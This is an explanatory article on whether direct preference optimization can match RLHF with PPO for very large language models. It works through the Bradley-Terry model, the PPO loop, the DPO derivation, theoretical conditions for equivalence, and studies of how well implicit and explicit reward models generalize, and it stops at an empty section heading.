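# Can DPO-style training match RLHF with PPO for very large language models?

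## The two training methods and the question of scale

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Both follow the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and both are meant to make the answers people prefer more likely. RLHF has two stages. The first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the judgements. The second uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO has only one stage, which trains the language model directly on the judged answers with an ordinary loss function.

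DPO is much simpler than PPO, but there is a long-running dispute over whether that simplicity lowers quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and reported that it did at least as well as PPO in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). OpenAI had already used PPO on a model of 175 billion parameters, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes. The DPO experiments therefore don't establish whether DPO can match PPO at that size or above.

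### Preference pairs

The probability that a language model answers a prompt $x$ with $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in $y$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the policy.

Preference training normally starts from a policy trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. However, SFT only gives the model examples to imitate, and writing a good answer takes more work than choosing between two.

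A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt, the answer the judge preferred ($y_w$) and the answer the judge rejected ($y_l$). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to blame a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it. The judge need not be a person. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 preference datasets, some with human judgements, some with judgements from language models, and some with preferences inferred from votes on web forums.

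Judges disagree. The labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So both training methods need a model of preference that leaves room for chance, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

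Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the better answer about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The formula also assumes that a single number can capture how much a judge prefers each answer, so it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Standard RLHF and DPO both make this assumption, so it gives neither an advantage.

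### RLHF with PPO, step by step

Engineers build the reward model from the SFT model. They replace its last layer, which normally outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, and then train it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs at a time, over 33,000 prompts. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers inside it. That isn't far below the rate at which the labelers agreed among themselves.

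The policy then trains to maximize this reward without wandering too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has diverged from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Fine-Tuning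 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a learned reward, a KL penalty and PPO.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so we can't directly differentiate the average reward through the sampling step, and RLHF uses reinforcement learning instead. Once the reward model is in place, PPO repeats the following loop many times, as described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

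1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. These prompts need no human labels (Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them).
2. The reward model scores each finished answer with one number.
3. The KL penalty comes off the score, token by token. Suppose that an answer scores 2.0, that the log-ratios between policy and reference add up to 5 over its tokens, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The net reward is then 1.5.
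4. A value network, itself a large language model, predicts at each token how much net reward is still to come. The difference between what came and what the network predicted is the advantage. If the value network had expected 1.2 at the first token of the answer above, the advantage there would be 0.3, and the policy should make that token more likely. A negative advantage calls for the opposite.
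5. The policy takes a few gradient steps on the batch, typically one to four, under a limit on how far it can usefully move. The value network trains on the same batch, to improve its predictions.

The limit in the last step is PPO's characteristic device. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and $A_t$ for the advantage. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

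$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the token still contributes in full. Clipping keeps one noisy batch from changing the policy too much. It limits change relative to the policy that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty compares the policy with its starting point.

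### What DPO leaves out

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and the KL-regularized objective, but it has no separate reward model. Rearranging the objective lets the policy's own probabilities define the reward. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The policy generates no answers during training, so DPO also needs no value network or clipped update. Each training step takes a stored pair, computes the probability of both answers under the policy and the reference model, and adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO therefore uses two networks where PPO uses four. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes the core of the loss in four lines of code.

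### Three differences under one name

"DPO against PPO" sounds like a contest between two algorithms. In practice the two standard recipes differ in at least three ways at once.

One difference between the methods is where the reward comes from. PPO's explicit reward model is a separate network, so it can be larger than the policy and can train on extra data. DPO's implicit reward is defined by the policy itself, so any limits of the policy also limit the reward.

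The methods also differ in where the answers come from. DPO in its original form is offline, meaning the compared answers are fixed before training begins. PPO is online, because the policy being trained generates the answers. Iterative recipes fall between the two, with developers resampling answers from the current policy between rounds. Although PPO always trains on fresh answers, the human judgements behind its reward model are often old. Ouyang and colleagues could gather new comparisons on the latest policy and retrain the reward model, but most of their comparisons came from the SFT models.

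Then there is the optimizer: a classification loss on pairs for DPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for PPO.

Some developers mix these choices. Lambert's lecture mentions two examples. Liquid AI trained its 2025 model LFM2 with a DPO variant on partly online data, and NVIDIA used a reward model to score the data for an offline stage of Nemotron 3's training that included DPO. Conversely, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer but, according to *Lecture 3* of the same course, keeps the same reinforcement-learning algorithms.

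| Recipe | Source of the reward | Source of the answers | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original form | The policy's own probabilities | Fixed in advance | Loss on pairs |
| Iterative DPO | The policy's own probabilities, with new labels from people, a judge model or a reward model | Resampled between rounds | Loss on pairs |
| RLHF with PPO | Explicit reward model | Sampled at every step | PPO |
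| RLVR | Checking program | Sampled at every step | PPO or a relative |

If PPO beats DPO on the same preference pairs, the cause might be a reward model that judges unfamiliar answers better than DPO's implicit reward does, the new answers the model generates during PPO training, or the algorithm itself. If the new answers explain the gap, iterative DPO might close it without PPO. If the reward model explains it, a developer could use that model to label new pairs and train on them with the DPO loss. Testing only the complete PPO recipe against DPO can't show which cause is responsible for a win, and a tie might result from two effects that cancel out.

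Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of reward model size under PPO by replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs, while keeping the policy at 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%, but the average over all their evaluations rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Because the experiment varied only the size of an explicit reward model, it provides no evidence about DPO's implicit reward or about whether online answers justify the computation needed to generate them.

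### What "scale" can mean

The word "scale" is used just as loosely. It most often means the total number of parameters in the policy, which determines how much memory the model occupies. But in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the number of these active parameters largely determines the arithmetic per token. A hypothetical model with 400 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones needs as much memory as a very large model, while its arithmetic per token is closer to that of a medium-sized one. The distinction may also affect how the algorithms behave. Lambert warns in his textbook that PPO's token-by-token probability ratios can behave erratically in large sparse models.

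A parameter count can mislead for RLHF because the method involves several networks. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of only 6 billion, so "PPO at 175 billion" describes only the size of the policy. They chose the smaller reward model partly to save compute and partly because training one at 175 billion could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network.

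The amount of preference data is a separate dimension of scale, and more data doesn't reliably give better results. Data quality mattered more than quantity when Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on different datasets. The model's average score was 56.9 with 500,000 pairs drawn from web votes and 61.0 with about 61,000 pairs that had model-written ratings for several aspects of each answer.

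Training compute is a separate measure of scale from data. Once a reward model exists, PPO can keep training on unlabelled prompts without new preference judgements, while offline DPO can only reuse its stored pairs. It is therefore not obvious whether a fair test should equalize data or compute. Giving both methods the same pairs may give PPO far more compute, while equalizing compute requires deciding how DPO should use its share.

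### Where the 70-billion figure comes from

The 70 billion parameters still often cited as the largest size at which anyone has tried DPO date from November 2023. That month, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) released Tülu 2, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 2, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They described the largest, with 70 billion parameters, as the "first stable demonstration" of DPO at that size. Scaling up from the 6 billion parameters of the original experiments six months earlier went surprisingly smoothly. The team reused the settings of Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, including a very low learning rate, and trained for three passes over a public preference dataset. The run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips.

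On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1% after DPO. Its average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1, and all of that loss came from TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test on which its score dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. The team's summary, that DPO improved open-ended answers without degrading capabilities, is therefore slightly overstated. A more important limitation here is that the experiment compared the model only before and after DPO, with no matching PPO run. It showed that DPO is stable and useful at 70 billion parameters, but not that it matches PPO at that size. Developers have since trained larger models with DPO, including ones with 340 and 405 billion parameters in 2024.

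## How DPO derives a reward from the model itself

DPO's implicit reward comes from solving the RLHF objective analytically. For any given reward, a formula gives the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and the training loss follows in a few lines of algebra. The algebra is the same for a model of any size, but it rests on assumptions about the policy and the data. Some of these may hold better in a larger model, while others don't depend on size.

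### The derivation

For one prompt $x$ and some reward $r$, the two terms of the objective combine into a single average over the policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

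This multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

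$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we put this expression back into the objective, the reference model drops out and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

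Even with the formula, $\pi^*$ is hard to compute. Zeng and colleagues point out that an exact calculation requires listing every possible answer, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 16 billion answers of just two tokens.

DPO gets around the sum by using only the expression for the reward. The troublesome term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, it cancels between two answers to the same prompt:

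$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. With $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ standing for the implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs, is

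$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

It is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, any reward function can be written in this form after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the form doesn't limit which preferences the reward can represent.

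### A worked example

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair of answers as follows.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −45 | −53 |
| Log of the ratio | +5 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | +0.5 | −0.5 |

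Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them begin at zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After training, the margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a judge picks the preferred answer has risen from 50% to 73%.

The policy changes much more than the prediction does. The reference model made the rejected answer about seven times as likely as the preferred one, while the trained policy makes the preferred answer about 3,000 times as likely as the rejected one. When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward correspond to large differences in probability.

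The gradient of the loss shows how training gets there:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The $\sigma$ in front weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong order, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. In the example, this weight starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.27. It would be 0.73 for a pair that the implicit reward misranked by the same margin.

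This weighting appears to matter. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones but doesn't use the weight. On a summarization task, the model produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to lowering probabilities without constraint.

However, the loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen to −55 and that of the rejected answer to −63, the implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1.5, but the margin would still be 1.0 and the loss 0.313. Both answers would have become less likely, and the probability they lost would have gone to answers outside the pair.

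### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimizing the same objective as RLHF. Apart from the Bradley-Terry model, which both methods use, this equivalence requires that the policy can express $\pi^*$ and that the data contain enough judgements to determine the preference probabilities. The reference model must also be able to produce all the relevant answers, the comparisons must provide information about them, and training must find the minimum of the loss. The equivalence is to an ideal RLHF that optimizes its reward perfectly. PPO only approximates that ideal, so DPO could fall short of it and still match PPO.

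Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the RLHF optimum must make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. In the worked example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 2 lower than the rejected answer's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the condition requires the preferred answer's true reward to be more than 0.2 higher than the rejected answer's.

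Suppose the true gap is only 0.1. The RLHF optimum moves the log-probability gap from −2 to −1, which leaves the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimize different objectives in such cases. But the algebra above doesn't seem to depend on their condition. A true reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of judgements favour the preferred answer. The DPO loss, averaged over judgements in that proportion, is lowest at a margin of 0.1, which also puts the log-probability gap at −1, so both methods arrive at the same unsatisfying policy. Their argument still usefully warns that the DPO loss can fall while the model continues to favour the rejected answer.

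### A policy that can express the optimum

The derivation treats the policy as a table in which training can set the probability of each answer separately. But a language model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the policy can't express the optimum, DPO settles on the closest reward that the policy can express, where "closest" gives more weight to the pairs of answers that occur more often in the data. The outcome therefore depends on which comparisons people collect, even if the data are unlimited and free of errors.

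Their example has three possible answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the probabilities of the answers are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at zero, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising the probability of the first answer necessarily lowers the probability of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, the first usually wins and DPO raises $\theta$.

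For example, when $\beta$ is 10, DPO sets $\theta$ to about 0.1, which gives probabilities of roughly 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33 and lowers the average true reward from 2.00 to 1.97. RLHF with the correct reward would move $\theta$ the other way, to about −0.05, and raise the average to about 2.02. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas developers often use a $\beta$ near 0.1. They prove that the failure can happen, but not that it is common in real models.

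Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also considered reward models that are too weak to represent the true reward. Assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization, they found that whether DPO or RLHF achieves more true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, depends on what the reward model and the policy can each represent.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Which method does better |
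|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and better in some cases |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and better in some cases |
| No | No | They tie if both can express the same set of rewards; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the judgements, which can be a different policy, as in the three-answer example. When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information in its first stage that it can't recover in the second, while DPO can fit the optimum directly.

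Shi and colleagues found a case with a weak policy in which online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, did no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF. In another case, where the reward model and the policy could express the same set of rewards but not the true one, online DPO beat RLHF.

They tested these predictions on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using a dataset about safe answers and an existing harmlessness model as the source of true rewards. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model strong, and lost when the policy was strong and the reward model weak. This fits the theory, but the "strong" reward model was the harmlessness model itself,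 so RLHF was trained on the true rewards, which no developer has in practice.

A larger policy can usually express more, so enlarging only the policy should move a project towards the rows of the table where DPO ties or wins. This is an inference, because no theorem gives the size at which a language model can express the optimum or guarantees that training will find it. When the reward model is far smaller than the policy, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues, it seems the more likely bottleneck. If developers enlarge both networks until each is good enough, the theory predicts a tie.

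There is a complication, which is that the policy has the harder job even when both networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy has to assign the right probability to every token along the way, and the right probability for an early token depends on what is likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues make this precise with a function $q^*$. For the last token of an answer, $q^*$ is simply the reward. For any earlier token,

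$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token, and $y_{<t}$ and $y_{\le t}$ are the parts of the answer before and up to token $t$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by a factor proportional to $\exp(q^*/\beta)$. So a simple reward, such as one for ending with the correct number, can require complicated changes to the probabilities of all the tokens before it. Shi and colleagues offer this as a reason why small reward models often work acceptably in practice while small policies don't.

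### Enough preference data

If 73% of judges prefer one answer to another, the average DPO loss is lowest when the margin is 1.0. But a dataset often holds only one judgement of each pair. For a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.313 at a margin of 1 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.049 at 3, so no margin is best. Only similar pairs with the opposite verdict limit the margin. An explicit reward model has the same problem, since it minimizes the same loss. RLHF, however, applies its KL penalty in a separate, later stage, to the answers that the policy produces.

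The harder target also suggests that DPO needs more comparisons than a reward model does. To prove this, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the model outputs just two tokens. The model describes answers by $d$ features, but the part of the reward that it has to learn depends on only $k$ of them. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy can't, because its target for the first token mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities for the second, and the mixture generally involves all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in predicted reward differences is of order

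$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves open.

The proven advantage also belongs to a kind of reward model that standard RLHF doesn't use. To reach the rate of $k \log d/n$, the reward model must train under an explicit limit on how many features it may use, and finding the best fit under such a limit generally takes a great deal of computation. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$, and with that much data the faster method's guarantee is no better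 than DPO's rate. Shi and colleagues also say that their theorems don't directly extend to answers of three or more tokens, although they expect the intuition to carry over.

In an experiment closer to practice, they trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies from the same 774-million-parameter model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards at judging both which answer was better and which was safer. This is some evidence of a real difference in data efficiency, though the model was several hundred times smaller than the largest models trained with DPO.

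It isn't clear whether scaling a model to hundreds of billions of parameters helps here. A policy large enough to express the optimum may have a larger $d$, which in the theory requires more comparisons for the same accuracy. Using a larger model to fix a weak policy could therefore make the shortage of data worse, as Shi and colleagues suggest. But the theorem concerns linear models with fixed features. No theorem covers large pretrained models, which have better features and may learn more from each pair.

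### Support on the relevant answers

The proof by Rafailov and colleagues needs a reference model that gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models of any size do this, because the function that turns their raw scores into token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. It is harder to cover the possible answers in the comparison data. If an answer appears in no comparison, the DPO loss has no term for it, and its probability can change only as a side effect of updates to other answers.

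Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about these side effects in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* For a given dataset, every policy that ideal RLHF could produce by fitting a reward model to the data and then optimizing that reward also minimizes the DPO loss. But some policies that minimize the DPO loss could not come from ideal RLHF.

Half of the theorem follows from the derivation, because any reward that fits the data best corresponds to a policy with the same loss. DPO can therefore end up with every bad policy that a flawed reward model could lead to. For the other half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers and one comparison, in which a judge preferred answer 1 to answer 2.

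| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$. For any positive $a$, the loss is lowest when $b$ is zero. DPO could therefore put 90% of the probability on answer 3, which no judge has compared with another answer. RLHF can't do this, because its optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by some factor, and the reference probability of answer 3 is zero.

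The counterexample is valid, but it depends on the reference model giving answer 3 zero probability, which the conditions of the original DPO proof exclude. Suppose the probability were one in a million instead. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy in the middle row would have an implicit reward of about 1.4 for answer 3 and about −0.2 for answer 1. If an explicit reward model fitted the comparison equally well and gave those scores, ideal RLHF would produce the same policy. So the two methods seem to have the same set of possible solutions if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. This is an inference from the correspondence between rewards and policies; Xu and colleagues don't draw it.

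The two methods can still differ in which solution they tend to find. If answer 3 starts to appear during PPO training, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. Offline DPO never generates answer 3, so its training never checks whether that answer is good.

A small simulation by Xu and colleagues fits this account. They used eight prompts, eight possible answers and small neural networks, and left many pairs of answers out of the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also gave too high a reward to some answers it hadn't trained on, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect. PPO also did better than DPO in their experiments with real language models, although those involve much more than this mechanism.

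The dataset contains the same comparisons however large the model is. A larger model may be better at predicting how judges would rank answers similar to those in the data, which would make the gaps less harmful. But a more flexible policy can also fit the same pairs in more ways, and these can differ more on other answers. The derivation and these theorems don't show which effect is stronger. If the missing answers are unlike anything in the data, someone has to sample them and have them judged by a person or a reward model that is reliable on unfamiliar text.

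## How well implicit and explicit reward models judge unseen answers

No preference dataset includes every answer a policy might give, so RLHF and DPO both depend on how well a reward learned from some answers generalizes to others. To measure this, researchers train an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model, using the same preference pairs and the same loss, then test both on new pairs.

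The two models differ only in how they compute the score. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, from which its last layer predicts the next token. An explicit reward model computes the score $u \cdot h_{x,y}$, a weighted sum of the entries of $h_{x,y}$, the hidden state at the end of the answer, with learned weights $u$. An implicit reward model computes the score from token probabilities instead.

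The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

A DPO policy's accuracy as a judge matters even though few developers use it as one. The gap between the implicit rewards of two answers is $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds since training began. So if the implicit reward ranks a new pair wrongly, DPO has shifted the odds towards the worse answer. In PPO, the explicit reward model scores whatever the policy writes during training, so the policy also learns the reward model's errors on new answers.

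### Accuracy on other datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B (B stands for billion parameters). They trained on three datasets: human judgements of conversations with an Anthropic model (HH-RLHF), user votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and judgements by GPT-4 (UltraFeedback). They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

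On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit model, effectively a tie. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

For both kinds of reward model, the drop in accuracy on new datasets was larger than the gap between the two kinds. When Gemma-2B was trained on HH-RLHF, the explicit and implicit versions both scored 70.8% on held-out pairs. On the other datasets, the explicit version averaged 64.1% and the implicit version 59.7%. But after training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored about 1 point higher than the explicit one on two of the five other datasets.

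Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the answers separately, again with Gemma-2B. In one test, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a different language model wrote the answers. The explicit model was more accurate in both.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise describes DPO as trading some generalization for simpler optimization. Later experiments suggest that DPO generalizes less well to some kinds of new data but not others.

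### New wording and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of changes in wording and changes in subject separately. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback. Both kinds of reward model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on new pairs reflects generalization rather than a failure to fit the training data.

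For the test of wording, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in the held-out chat pairs or translated them into French and Spanish. For the test of subject, the reward models judged mathematics and code from RewardBench, a standard collection of tests for reward models, and mathematics from another dataset, RewardMATH. The team also repeated the experiment with 1,000 RewardMATH pairs as the training data. These are the average accuracies over the six models:

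| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
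| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The explicit models did better with new wording, while the implicit models did as well or better on most new subjects. The strangest result is on RewardBench mathematics, where the implicit models scored 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues explain the 51.5% by treating one mathematics dataset as a rewording of the other. They leave open why implicit models do so well on mathematics and code after training on chat.

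The gap of more than 10 points on held-out chat also needs explaining, because Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset. One likely reason is the amount of data. They trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, roughly 50 times as many as the study with the larger gap, and the explicit model led by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B and had no lead with Mistral-7B. A larger dataset contains more ways of wording a good answer, so fewer test answers use wording that is new to the model. The two teams also used different values of $\beta$ and different numbers of passes over the data, so this comparison can't establish that the amount of data caused the difference. But if it did, the 10-point gap is weak evidence about DPO with the much larger datasets that developers often use.

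Razin and colleagues also ran a smaller test that isolates the effect of wording almost completely. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Every preferred answer expressed agreement, such as "yes" or "sure", and every rejected one expressed disagreement, such as "no" or "never". The reward models then ranked new answers that used words such as "certainly" and "nope".

The explicit models ranked all the new pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% of them correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so DPO had systematically shifted the odds towards disagreement when the answers used different words. The task was artificial, with a handful of stock answers and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary training, but its direction is the same as in the paraphrased chat data.

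### Why wording matters more for the implicit reward

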